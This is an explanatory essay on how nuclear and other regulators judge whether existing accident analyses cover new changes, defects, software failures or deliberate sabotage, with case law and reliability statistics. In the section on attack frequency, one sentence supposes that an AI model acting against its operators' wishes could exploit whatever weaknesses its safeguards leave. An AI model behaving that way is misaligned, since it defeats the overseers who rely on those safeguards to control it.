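The rule for changes is section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR 50.59. An owner must first establish that a change is safe, and only then does the rule determine whether the NRC has to approve it in advance. A safe change can still need approval. The owner always needs it to change the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. For other changes covered by the rule, the owner needs approval if the change would do any of the following:

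1. make an accident already analysed more than minimally more frequent;
2. make an analysed malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. increase the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally;
4. increase the consequences of an analysed malfunction more than minimally;
5. create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any already analysed;
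6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any already analysed;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for the fuel cladding, the coolant system or the containment, the three barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from a method of analysis described in the safety report.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, explains how to apply these tests in *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), known as NEI 96-07. It defines "consequences" as radiation dose, so the tests on consequences would miss other kinds of harm. Security plans have their own rule, and whether accident analysis can cover sabotage is a separate dispute.

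Under the guidance, an increase in dose counts as "minimal" if it is at most 10% of the gap between the present dose and the legal limit, and the new dose should also stay below a lower guideline that the NRC sets for each accident. In the guidance's examples of an accident while handling fuel, the limit for a dose to the thyroid is 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the guideline is 75 rem. An owner may raise the calculated dose from 50 to 70 rem without approval, because the increase of 20 rem is less than 10% of the 250 rem gap. Another owner needs approval to go from 25 to 65 rem, because the increase of 40 rem is more than 10% of the 275 rem gap. This applies even though the second plant would still have the lower dose, because the rule is meant to catch departures from what the NRC reviewed.

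By the same arithmetic, two unrelated changes could take a plant from 25 to 50 rem and then from 50 to 65 rem without approval, although a single change from 25 to 65 rem would need it. Medical researchers worry about a similar accumulation of small increases in drug trials. Here the guideline of 75 rem limits the accumulation, because the guideline does not rise with the plant's own figure.

### An accident "of a different type"

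To decide whether a change could create a different type of accident, the Nuclear Energy Institute tells owners to list the types of accident in the safety report, list the credible accidents the change could create, and check whether the accidents in the report bound the new ones. Owners cannot use a percentage to decide this.

In one of its examples, an owner wants to run a small pipe carrying high-energy fluid through an area that already contains a larger one. The safety report covers a break in the larger pipe, and a break in the small pipe is less severe, so it isn't an accident of a different type. This is reasonable only if "in the same area" means close enough that both breaks threaten the same equipment. If the small pipe ran right beside a control cable that a jet from the larger pipe could not reach, comparing the breaks by size would miss a new demand on a safeguard.

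A new cause of an already analysed accident doesn't count as a new type of accident. If a new valve gives the plant another way to lose feedwater, which the steam generators need to carry heat away, the accident is still a loss of feedwater. The owner only has to check that the valve doesn't increase the frequency of that accident more than minimally.

The guidance also limits the test to accidents about as likely as those already in the safety report. An accident that needs several independent failures doesn't qualify, however strange it is. But a change can make a formerly incredible accident credible. The guidance gives the example of several steam generator tubes rupturing at once, which analysts have studied extensively but safety reports may leave out because it is so improbable. If a change made it as likely as the accidents in the report, it could count as a different type even though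 its physics wasn't new.

So "type" in this rule covers likelihood as well as mechanism, which spares owners from considering every imaginable accident. But an owner who underestimates the probability of a new accident can leave it out of the comparison, so the rule again depends on the judgement about credibility that frustrated Beck.

### A malfunction "with a different result"

Equipment failures are compared by their outcomes, not their causes. If a replacement pump can break in a new way, this makes no difference as long as the safety report already covers the pump failing to run. Similarly, a report that already assumes a machine fails needn't discuss the failure of the pump that supplies its lubricating oil.

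Regulators can compare a new hazard with an accident already analysed because a well-made analysis assumes a failure regardless of its cause. The emergency cooling calculation, for example, assumes that one pump is unavailable, and the fuel gets equally hot whether a bearing seized or a fuse blew.

A change can still produce a new outcome. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes an owner who adds a normally open vent line to the outlet of an emergency cooling pump. A fault could now let gas into the pipework and stop the system from working properly, even with the pump running. If the old analysis covered only whether the pump ran, it does not include this outcome.

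The cause becomes important again when it can affect several pieces of equipment. Some safety reports assume that only one "train", a complete set of equipment that can do the job alone, fails because the other train is separate. Under the guidance, the owner should look further for new outcomes if a change connects the trains or introduces something that could disable both. One example in the guidance is replacing analogue equipment with digital equipment.

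### Why the NRC rewrote the rule in 1999

Until 1999, an owner needed approval if a change raised an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC's 1997 draft *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* gives the old definition. A change raised such a question if the probability or consequences of an analysed accident or malfunction "may be increased", if it might create a different type of accident or malfunction, or if it reduced a margin of safety set out in the basis for the technical specifications. Read literally, "may be increased" includes any increase, however small.

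In practice owners read the rule less literally. Many relied on a 1989 industry guide, which the NRC considered generally sound but could not endorse because parts of it were inconsistent with the rule. The NRC reviewed how owners were using the rule after recognising that the owner of Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, had carried out refuelling outages in ways that the reactor's safety report didn't allow for. It found that owners and NRC staff understood some of the basic terms differently. Safety reports lacked some information they should have contained, and both sides had difficulty finding records of the original design assumptions, which an owner needs to make a reliable comparison.

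Owners also complained, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, that they were preparing long applications for changes that hardly affected the plant and withdrawing some beneficial changes to avoid the process. The 1999 revision, the first in more than 30 years, let owners make changes without approval if the effect on safety was minimal. It replaced the test on the margin of safety with the tests on barrier limits and on methods of analysis. It also changed the wording on malfunctions from "of a different type" to "with a different result".

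That last change made the rule easier to apply, because engineers can think of almost endless new ways for a pump to fail, but the outcomes are few. It also means that a new failure mechanism matters only if someone working for the owner can trace it to an outcome that the report doesn't contain. The NRC kept the old wording for accidents.

The Institute judged that owners had controlled changes effectively even under the old rule. This is the industry's opinion of its own work, not a measured error rate. To measure one, someone would have to fully analyse a sample of changes that owners had treated as covered and count the mistakes. Owners document their evaluations and report the changes to the NRC, so inspectors can check them afterwards, but finding an error on paper depends on someone noticing the accident that the evaluation missed. The years before 1999 do show that owners can use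 a written procedure constantly while disagreeing with the regulator about what it means.

### When the analysis itself turns out to have a gap

The US Department of Energy (DOE), whose contractors run nuclear laboratories, weapons plants and waste sites, still uses the term "unreviewed safety question". Its rule is in Part 830 of the same title of federal regulations. The version issued in 2001 defines the term much as the NRC used to, but also counts a question as unreviewed if the safety analysis may not bound the situation or may be inadequate in some other way.

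This addition covers cases where nobody has proposed a change. Suppose a contractor finds that drums of waste hold more solvent than the fire analysis assumed. The contractor must first put the facility in a safe condition, perhaps by stopping work near the drums, and tell the DOE. It must then determine whether the discovery is an unreviewed safety question and report the result. Before lifting any restrictions, it must send the DOE a safety evaluation of the situation.

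At Davis-Besse and South Texas, engineers argued about whether old analyses covered an existing defect. The DOE's procedure makes the contractor act as though the comparison might fail until someone has checked it. An analyst who hopes to resume work therefore has a reason to finish the check but can't presume the answer. The procedure costs more when the worry turns out to be groundless, and the contractor still does most of the evaluation.

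At plants licensed by the NRC, owners deal with newly found defects mainly through their quality-assurance programmes. The change rule applies if an owner wants to leave the defect in place. The Nuclear Energy Institute gives the example of a heat exchanger that no longer transfers heat as well as it should. An owner who proposes to accept it "as-is" must trace the effects through the plant. After an accident, the water in the containment would be warmer, which would raise the pressure there. If the new peak exceeded the containment's design pressure, the owner would need a licence amendment. The fuel cladding would also get hotter, but a more specific rule on emergency cooling covers that.

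### Replacing analogue controls with software

Digital controls are the hardest case for the "different result" test because they add a new source of common-cause failure. Channels that run the same program contain the same mistakes and can fail together, whereas analogue channels mostly wear out or break one at a time.

Suppose a shutdown system has four channels and needs any two of them to work. If each fails independently once in 1,000 demands, the chance that three or more fail at once is about four in a billion. Now suppose all four run the same software, and a rare combination of signals triggers a fault that disables them all once in 100,000 demands. The chance that the system fails is now at least one in 100,000, about 2,500 times higher. Adding a fifth channel with the same software wouldn't reduce the risk from this fault.

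Safety reports mostly deal with single failures. The NRC treats the loss of the whole shutdown system from a shared cause as beyond the design basis and sets separate requirements for it. A plant owner who installs shared software may therefore create a failure that the usual accident analyses don't cover.

Whether a software failure counts under the change rule depends partly on how likely it is. That is hard to quantify, because software fails when particular conditions expose an existing mistake, not because a part wears out. In 2018 the NRC clarified that owners could argue qualitatively that a failure was unlikely enough, using the design's features, the quality of the development process and operating experience. They had to show that the failure was much less likely than the single failures in the safety report, and about as unlikely as shared failures that such reports leave out,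 such as those from maintenance or calibration errors. This test is itself a bounding comparison, and part of its reference is weak because the safety report doesn't analyse the maintenance and calibration errors. The agency did not extend this approach to complete replacements of reactor protection systems.

The other difficulty is deciding whether to compare equipment failures or their effects on the reactor. A plant might have two feedwater pumps, each with its own analogue controller, and a safety report that covers the failure of one controller, which stops one pump. If the owner installs digital controllers that run the same program, a single fault can stop both pumps. Losing both is a different equipment failure from losing one. But the report also analyses a complete loss of normal feedwater, which the NRC lists among the events that a plant should expect in its lifetime, so the owner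 has already analysed the effect on the reactor.

NEI 96-07 allowed both readings. In one example, a digital feedwater control system creates no different result if its failures have the same end result as the old ones or a milder one. A page later, the document warns about digital upgrades that disable separate trains together. It tells owners to note whether the original analysis considered a malfunction at the level of a component or the whole system, but also to consider the nature of the change.

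The Nuclear Energy Institute tried to settle the question in Appendix D, a supplement on digital equipment, by having owners compare results at the level of the plant's safety analyses. On this view, the public is no worse off if a software fault leads to an accident with consequences no worse than those already analysed in the safety report. NRC staff objected in draft guidance in 2019, arguing that the rule refers to anything previously evaluated in the safety report, which includes failures of particular systems as well as accidents to the whole plant.

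The staff had good reason to care about the difference. If owners compare only final outcomes, a plant can lose the independence of one set of equipment after another while every accident still resembles something in the report. The tests on frequency offer some protection, since a shared fault makes a complete loss of feedwater more likely, but they depend on an estimate of how often software fails, which nobody has. The industry also had a fair point. Owners were putting off digital upgrades that could make plants more reliable, and requiring approval for every shared program would have discouraged them further.

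In June 2020 the NRC endorsed a revised Appendix D, with clarifications, in Regulatory Guide 1.187. Under this procedure, an owner identifies the functions that the change affects and checks whether the plant would still perform each one if the software failed. If the plant would not perform a function, the owner finds the safety analyses that depend on it and compares their results with the new result. In the feedwater example, the owner would have to record that one fault can now stop both pumps before turning to the analysis of a complete loss of feedwater. The revision made the steps clearer, but it could not provide evidence of how often engineers are right when they judge a software failure too unlikely to include.

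### What the NRC proposed in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and in July 2026 the agency published its proposal for reactors, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The proposal would change how owners apply some of the eight tests but keep the wording on different types of accident and different results. Comments closed on August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, aimed to have the commissioners review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

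The proposal would let owners use probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change makes accidents or malfunctions at most minimally more likely. They would calculate how much the change adds to the yearly frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. The NRC must already have accepted the owner's risk model for some other purpose, the model must fully cover the change, and the plant must keep its safety margins and layers of protection. This could make decisions more consistent, since engineers can easily disagree about what "minimal" means without a number. But a risk model covers only the scenarios its builders included, so it may miss a new kind of failure.

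A second proposal, on methods of analysis, may matter more for bounding comparisons. An owner now usually needs approval to switch to a new method unless the results are more cautious or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the method for that use. NRC staff preparing the 1999 revision pointed out that results from different methods can't validly be compared. The owner has to analyse the plant before and after the change with the same method. Otherwise a more optimistic computer model could hide a real increase in risk.

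The NRC now argues that this discourages owners from adopting better models. Under the proposal, owners could change methods without approval if the agency had approved their programme for testing models and quantifying their uncertainty. Reviewers would assess that programme for each method instead of assessing every new version of a model. Computing has improved greatly since the 1990s, and an old model that is cautious rather than realistic can obscure how a plant would behave. But some of the safety margin that reviewers accepted came from that caution. If a realistic model gives a lower peak pressure, the owner appears to have more room for the next change even though the plant is no safer.

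The list of accidents could change as well. The proposal would define design basis events, and draft guidance sorts events by how often they start. The NRC acknowledges that some events might be left out of the analysis as not credible. The proposal would also end the specific requirement to evaluate accidents in which a control rod shoots out of the core or drops from it, and let applicants propose another accident to test their control of the nuclear reaction. The NRC used the treatment of an ejected rod to explain why existing analyses covered the hole in the lid at Davis-Besse. A future plant without rod ejection in its safety report would need a different reference scenario for a similar hole.

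According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, the eight tests may not readily apply to new plants whose licences rest mainly on probabilistic risk assessment, so their owners may need exemptions and a different procedure for changes.

The proposed changes to 10 CFR 50.59 were still pending in October 2026, when the NRC finished its first major reactor rule under the president's order. That rule lets developers use results from government demonstration reactors when they apply to build commercial ones. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* explains that applicants must identify how the two reactors differ, including any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

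## Can an accident analysis cover a deliberate attack?

The federal rule on plant changes leaves sabotage to separate security plans, but opponents of nuclear plants raised it under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The Act requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, including reactor licences, and to tell the public what they considered. Opponents wanted these studies to include deliberate attacks. The NRC resisted, and in some cases added that its accident analyses already covered the consequences of an attack.

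### How the NRC made the comparison

An early case concerned the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC's staff thought that a numerical analysis of sabotage was beyond the state of the art, but judged that any added risk lay "within the uncertainties" of the risks they had calculated for severe accidents. The Third Circuit (1989), the federal appeals court for the region, let this stand because the challengers had proposed no meaningful way to assess the risk. But the staff's claim covered how often sabotage might happen as well as its consequences, and it is hard to see how they could know that a risk they couldn't estimate was small enough to fall within those uncertainties.

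The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1996 *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* (NUREG-1437) makes a narrower claim. The statement covers questions common to all plants, so that each licence renewal review need not repeat them. The commission wrote that it did not reasonably expect sabotage, but that if sabotage happened, it expected the core damage and radioactive release to be "no worse than those expected from internally initiated events", meaning accidents that start with a failure inside the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2024) has since issued a second revision, but the court disputes concerned the 1996 wording.

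The claim is strong because the usual reason for ignoring the cause of an equipment failure also applies to sabotage. The core heats up in the same way and contains the same radioactive material whether the cooling fails by accident or through sabotage. In the severe accidents used for the comparison, safeguards have failed and the core is damaged, so an attacker who disabled those safeguards would bring the plant to a state that analysts had already studied.

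However, the NRC stated an expectation and gave no calculation for sabotage. It had studied other external events, such as earthquakes and fires, at several plants, but none of those studies included sabotage. The risk from these events was comparable to that of internal accidents in most cases, but at Zion, Limerick and Indian Point they could add significantly to the total. The agency also argued that losses from the reactor in a very large earthquake would be small compared with the destruction from the earthquake itself, but this argument doesn't apply to an attack on the plant alone.

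### What changes when someone intends the harm

Accident analysis treats the moment of an accident as random. To estimate the risk at each plant, the NRC weighted the surrounding population by how often the wind blew in each direction. Suppose a release would expose 100,000 people on one day in ten and 1,000 people on the other nine. The average is 10,900, but an attacker who picks the day could expose about nine times that many with the same release. An average over all days would therefore not cover the attack, but an analysis of the worst accident on the worst day would, because an accident could also happen on that day.

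Attackers can also defeat several safeguards together. If two safeguards each fail independently once in 1,000 demands, both fail once in a million. Now suppose an attacker tries to disable both, defeats one in 10% of attempts, and in half of those also defeats the other. Both then fail in one attempt out of 20. An accident analysis can't supply that figure because it measures the equipment's reliability, not its resistance to attack. The availability condition for a valid comparison therefore fails. Common-cause failures, such as a flood that disables two pumps, are the nearest equivalent among accidents, but they don't involve anyone deliberately targeting the second safeguard.

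Frequency is the hardest number to carry over from accidents to attacks. An accident's frequency stays roughly constant while the plant and its maintenance stay the same, and it falls predictably when engineers fix a weakness. If ten equally likely faults can cause a release, removing nine cuts the frequency by 90%. But an attacker who can find the tenth may be almost as likely to succeed as before, and an AI model acting against its operators' wishes might likewise exploit whatever weakness its safeguards leave. In the Limerick case, Steven Sholly of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted at least eleven acts of insider sabotage between 1971 and 1981 and argued that analysts could therefore assess the risk. His count gives a past rate of about one a year, but it doesn't show how future attackers will react to new defences.

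A deliberate attack differs in kind from an accident, even when the physical damage is identical. A scale of damage doesn't measure whether someone chose to cause it, and the relevant safeguards against an attack include guards and staff screening as well as pumps and valves. In guidance on accident analysis, the Department of Energy (2002) listed equipment malfunction, human error and natural phenomena as possible causes. An analyst who worked only from that list would have no reason to study a potential attacker.

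### Whether an agency must consider attack at all

In December 2001 the utility PG&E applied for a licence to store spent fuel in up to 140 casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and others asked the NRC to study the environmental effects of an attack. The NRC refused, saying that an attack was too far removed from the licensing decision, that nobody could determine its risk, that NEPA did not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place to discuss security secrets.

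*San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Thomas, 2006), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected all four of the NRC's arguments. The court held that the NRC could not reasonably call attacks remote and speculative as a matter of law while it was conducting a "top to bottom" review of security against them. The agency could study a site's vulnerabilities and the possible releases without a numerical probability. The challengers had asked for the range of likely effects, not the most extreme one. Secrecy might justify a modified procedure, but it didn't excuse the agency from the study.

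The court did not judge a bounding comparison, because none of the NRC's four reasons was one, and Thomas expressly left the merits open. The comparison in NUREG-1437 would have been a poor fit anyway, because it concerns damage to a reactor core and the casks would hold fuel already removed from the reactor.

The ruling soon affected a biological laboratory that the Department of Energy (DOE) was building at its Livermore site in California. In 2006, the Ninth Circuit upheld the laboratory's environmental assessment in every respect except its failure to consider a terrorist attack (Smith 2012, *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. DOE*), so the DOE had to consider one.

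The Third Circuit took the opposite view in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Roth, 2009). New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack before renewing the Oyster Creek plant's licence for 20 years. The court held that licence renewal lacked a "reasonably close causal relationship" with the effects of such an attack. The NRC has no authority over the airspace, and an attack would require both a crime and a failure by the agencies responsible for preventing it.

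An agency that describes attacks as just like accidents makes it harder to argue that attacks are somebody else's responsibility. Roth used a list of factors from negligence law to decide whether an attacker's act breaks the chain of responsibility. One factor is whether the intervening person causes harm "different in kind" from what would otherwise have resulted. A successful attack would have consequences similar to those of a severe accident, so this factor counted against the NRC, although the other five favoured it.

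Legal Planet's blog post *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) noted that the two appeals courts now disagreed about what the law obliges an agency to study. That disagreement has no bearing on whether accident analyses give the right answer. The obligation to consider attacks continued in the western states. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the Navy had to address a possible attack on a site in downtown San Diego, and then accepted the study the Navy had done.

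### Whether the comparison was sound

In the Oyster Creek case the NRC also argued, as a fallback, that it had already done any review NEPA might require. Roth accepted this as an independent ground for the decision. NUREG-1437 had found that the effects of sabotage would be no worse than those of internal accidents, and a further study had looked at ways to reduce severe accidents at Oyster Creek itself. New Jersey had never explained why an aircraft attack would have different effects.

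This comes closer to approving the comparison, but it rests on procedure and the burden of proof. The NRC had written its generic findings into a regulation, and a challenger can't normally contest a regulation during the review of a single plant, so New Jersey should have asked for a waiver or a rule change. Following the Limerick decision, the court also required the state to show that the NRC could assess the risk more meaningfully than it already had. The judges didn't ask what evidence supported the NRC's expectation. New Jersey's silence isn't evidence against the comparison either.

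Outsiders may find that burden hard to meet, because the details of a plant's security are secret. Mothers for Peace ran into this problem when the NRC prepared a supplementary assessment for the Diablo Canyon casks. According to Smith, the agency described the features that made the risk at the site low, then used a "maximum credible event" to set an upper bound on the impact. The group challenged the assessment and asked for a closed hearing where it could see the sensitive information. *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (Thomas, 2011) denied the petition.

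The laboratory in the Livermore dispute would handle organisms that can cause serious or lethal disease. In its reference scenario, which came from the US Army, a centrifuge leaks, part of its contents becomes airborne, and the ventilation system carries the contaminated air outside through filters. The Department of Energy's *Final Revised Environmental Assessment* (2008) argued that a direct attack on the building would have no worse consequences than the accidents and natural catastrophes already considered, and that the centrifuge scenario covered those.

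It is plausible to compare an attack with an accidental breach of the walls, because similar damage to a building should have similar effects. The comparison between a breach and a centrifuge leak is weaker. The Army's model assumed that filters caught 95% of the organisms, so that 5% got out. Air that leaves through a broken wall passes through no filter, and up to 20 times as much could escape if the same quantity were airborne. The DOE had reasons to expect less, since the laboratory would usually have little material in use, and fire, sunlight and drying would kill many of the organisms. Those reasons may well be good, but they are estimates from outside the centrifuge model.

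The Department of Energy also pointed out that a substantial release in a catastrophe would require several unlikely conditions to coincide. That is a good argument about earthquakes, but it is much weaker for a deliberate attack, because an attacker can choose when to act.

The DOE did not use the centrifuge accident to assess theft. It argued that one more laboratory would add little risk from outsiders, who could obtain the same organisms in nature or from the many less secure laboratories among the country's more than 1,350 at this safety level. It conceded that theft by an insider "could have very serious consequences" and relied on staff screening, security procedures and management controls to prevent it. Estimating the harm from a ventilation leak does not establish an upper limit on the harm somebody could do with stolen material.

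The DOE's treatment of probability was inconsistent. It explained that analysts cannot estimate a person's intent, which is likely to change over time, yet it called the probability of a successful attack "extremely low" because of the site's security. As evidence, it cited a 2004 review that gave the guard force the highest possible rating. In 2008, the DOE's own inspectors gave the force the lowest possible rating after an assessment that included a mock attack on another part of the site. The DOE decided that this did not change its conclusions, and the court deferred to the DOE.

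Smith upheld the whole assessment. He wrote that the judges had to decide whether the DOE had taken a "hard look" at the danger and reasonably supported its choice of model. Whether they thought the centrifuge model was the best method "is not the inquiry before us". Tri-Valley CAREs, the group that brought the case, had tried to submit a report by the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, on the alleged inadequacy of centrifuge models for terrorist attacks. The trial court refused to admit the report because the group had not followed a local procedural rule, and the appeals court agreed, so the judges never weighed it against the DOE's model.

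### Which claims carry over from accident to attack

Analysts make three claims when they say an old accident covers a new hazard, and only the claim about consequences can still hold when the hazard is deliberate. For it to hold, the reference scenario must include the loss of every safeguard an attacker could disable, use the worst time and place rather than an average, and measure the type of harm the attacker could do. A core melt with failed containment may meet these conditions for a direct attack on a reactor. The Livermore centrifuge leak meets them less well for a direct attack, and not at all for theft.

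The claim about frequency doesn't hold for a deliberate attack, because the rate of past accidents can't be used to estimate how often somebody will try to cause one. The claim about safeguards needs new evidence. The same pumps might cool the core after an attack, but analysts would have to show that the attacker couldn't disable them, and they can't do that with records of ordinary breakdowns.

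NUREG-1437 also concluded that the risk from sabotage was small, but that conclusion relied on the NRC's security regulations, and an accident analysis doesn't test how well those regulations work.

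## What the record of earlier systems can show statistically

A record of operation is good evidence about unintended failures, but past accidents can't show how often somebody will attack a plant. The evidence about failures is stronger when the record is longer and when the new system closely resembles the old one, and statisticians have quantified both effects.

### What a run without failures proves

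Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone calls on it. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent demands without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To find an upper bound on $p$, an analyst asks which value would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if $n$ trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$. So 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim that the probability is at most about one in 1,000, and no stronger claim. The true probability might be one in a million, but 3,000 trials can't distinguish that from one in 10,000.

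The rule makes very safe systems hard to verify. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that an automated vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that it was as safe as those drivers. This is equivalent to 100 vehicles driving continuously at 25 miles an hour for twelve and a half years (Strigini, 2021).

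The rule also assumes that future demands resemble past ones and that the system stays the same. Bishop and colleagues point out that a summer of test driving is a poor sample of winter conditions, and that one test car can't sample every region where a fleet will operate. A crane that moves itself around a factory may meet these conditions for years, but a car that drives on public roads and gets frequent software upgrades doesn't.

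Developers can do less testing if they test parts separately. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams. It gives a simplified example in which a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor never misses the pedestrian, the second misses once and the third misses twice. If the sensors fail independently, the car is estimated to fail to brake about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the whole car would take about 100,000 stops without a failure.

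Most of that saving comes from assuming independence, which the framework examines in a separate step. Suppose a shared cause blinds two sensors together once in 10,000 encounters. The car would then fail about ten times as often as estimated, but there is a 90% chance that this would not happen in 1,000 encounters.

### Replacing an old system with one thought to be no worse

When testing alone can't settle the matter, assessors can use Bayesian inference to combine test results with what they already believe. The textbook version requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. Researchers at City, University of London developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this requirement. An assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic prediction consistent with those beliefs.

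Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied the method to a new system that does the same job as an old one in the same surroundings, such as a replacement for a reactor's shutdown system. Let the old system's failure probability be $p_A$, and let $c$ be the assessor's confidence that the new system's failure probability, $p_B$, is no higher. Before any tests, the expected value of $p_B$ satisfies

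$$E[p_B] \;\le\; c\,p_A + (1-c)$$

The first term covers the case where the assessor is right that the new system is no worse than the old one. The new system could still be exactly as bad, so a cautious assessor assumes that it is. The second term covers the case where the assessor is wrong and there is no limit on how bad the new system could be, so the assessor has to allow for one that fails every time.

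If the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse, the bound on the new system's failure probability is 0.00099 + 0.01, or about 0.011. This is eleven times the old system's failure probability, and about nine tenths of it comes from the 1% doubt. Even if the old system failed only once in a million demands, the bound would still be about 0.010. With the original rate of once in 1,000 but only 90% confidence, the bound rises to about 0.10, a hundred times the old system's failure probability.

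A carefully built system is very unlikely to fail every time, and a few tests are enough to rule that out. The next figures follow from the formulas of Littlewood and colleagues and also include a 1% doubt about whether the old system's failure rate is as low as one in 1,000.

| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case failure probability if 90% sure it is no worse | If 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
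| 0 | 0.11 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Ten tests lower the bound considerably, but it never falls below one in 1,000, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor has not expressed any belief that either system might be better than that. To lower it further, the assessor needs grounds for thinking that the old system might have been much better than its bound. If the assessor is 50% confident that the old system had no faults and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, 10,000 tests without a failure lower the bound to 0.000037.

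Littlewood and colleagues also found that an assessor who is certain the new system is no worse than the old one can be misled by using the old system's range of likely failure rates as the starting point for the new one. This is cautious before testing but becomes too optimistic after tests without failures, because where the old system was good, the new one may only match it. In one of their examples, the cautious estimate after 100,000 tests without failures is about three times the estimate from this shortcut.

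The weak point is the confidence $c$. The numbers in these examples are arbitrary, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real assessment in which anyone had quantified $c$. A company that fixes a bug can reasonably expect an improvement, but repairs sometimes introduce new faults. The same mathematics applies when an old system moves to surroundings thought to be no more demanding. That belief can also be wrong, as it was when engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform on Ariane 5.

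Doubt has the same effect on claims that don't involve a predecessor, as Ord and colleagues showed for arguments that might be unsound. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies the same calculation to newly certified systems such as aircraft, and recommends backing up the main claim with weaker ones that could still hold if it failed.

Strigini (2025) pointed out that safety analyses often contain evidence for such fallback claims but do not state them. His example starts with 90% confidence in a risk of one in ten million and a worst case of one in 100, which together give an overall risk of about one in 1,000. Suppose the assessor can also show that, if the main claim is false, there is a 90% chance that the system still achieves one in 10,000. The overall risk then falls to about one in 9,000, a far larger reduction than a stricter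 main claim would give.

### Letting operation expand as confidence grows

A developer can start small and expand while nothing goes wrong, instead of trying to prove lifetime safety in advance. Bishop and colleagues worked out how much expansion an accident-free record justifies. The assessor begins with some confidence that the system has no dangerous design fault, then considers the worst case, a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to cause an accident soon.

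For 95% confidence that the next period will pass without an accident, the assessor needs the following confidence at the start:

| Length of the next period, compared with past operation | Initial confidence needed that the system has no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 50% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

In the last row, the record adds almost nothing. Anyone who uses one year of safe operation to predict a century of it must already have been 95% confident in that prediction before seeing the record.

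These periods are measured by total use, so a growing fleet gets through them faster. If initial confidence is high enough for an accident-free record to cover five times as much future use, a year without accidents covers five more years for a fleet of constant size. If vehicles have been joining the fleet at a steady rate since operation began, that same year covers only about another year and a half.

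A single accident invalidates the argument. This is reasonable early on, but it makes the method unsuitable for a large fleet, which will eventually have some accidents even if it is acceptably safe. Upgrades are also a problem because the clean record belongs to the earlier version. A developer can still use that record after showing that the upgrade did not make the vehicle less safe, but this again raises the question of how confident anyone can be that the new version is no worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that extends the replacement method to vehicles that change in this way.

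### Bounding an untested chemical by its class

Toxicologists often have no predecessor to compare an untested chemical with, but they have records for hundreds of other chemicals. They use the tested chemicals in a class to set a threshold of toxicological concern, a daily dose below which an untested chemical in that class is unlikely to harm anyone. The threshold helps them decide which of the many chemicals found in traces in food and packaging need testing.

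In 1996 Munro and colleagues collected animal test results for 613 chemicals and sorted the chemicals into three classes by molecular structure. For each chemical they took the highest dose at which the animals showed no effect, and for each class they found the 5th percentile of those doses. About 95% of the tested chemicals in a class therefore showed no effect at that dose. For the most toxic class, the 5th percentile was 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. They divided this by 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and among people, and multiplied it by a body weight of 60 kilograms to get a limit of 90 micrograms a day. The limit for the least toxic class was 1,800 micrograms a day.

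With the percentile alone, about one untested chemical in 20 would be more toxic than the reference value allows for, even if the tested chemicals were a fair sample. The method therefore relies on the factor of 100 to protect people from most of those. The 613 tested chemicals were also not a random sample, because someone had a reason to test each of them.

Current versions of the method exclude some groups of chemicals, however small the dose, and a chemical from any of these groups needs its own assessment. Aflatoxin-like substances and N-nitroso compounds are excluded because some of them cause cancer at extremely low doses, and dioxins because they accumulate in the body. Metals and proteins are also excluded because the database doesn't represent them properly.

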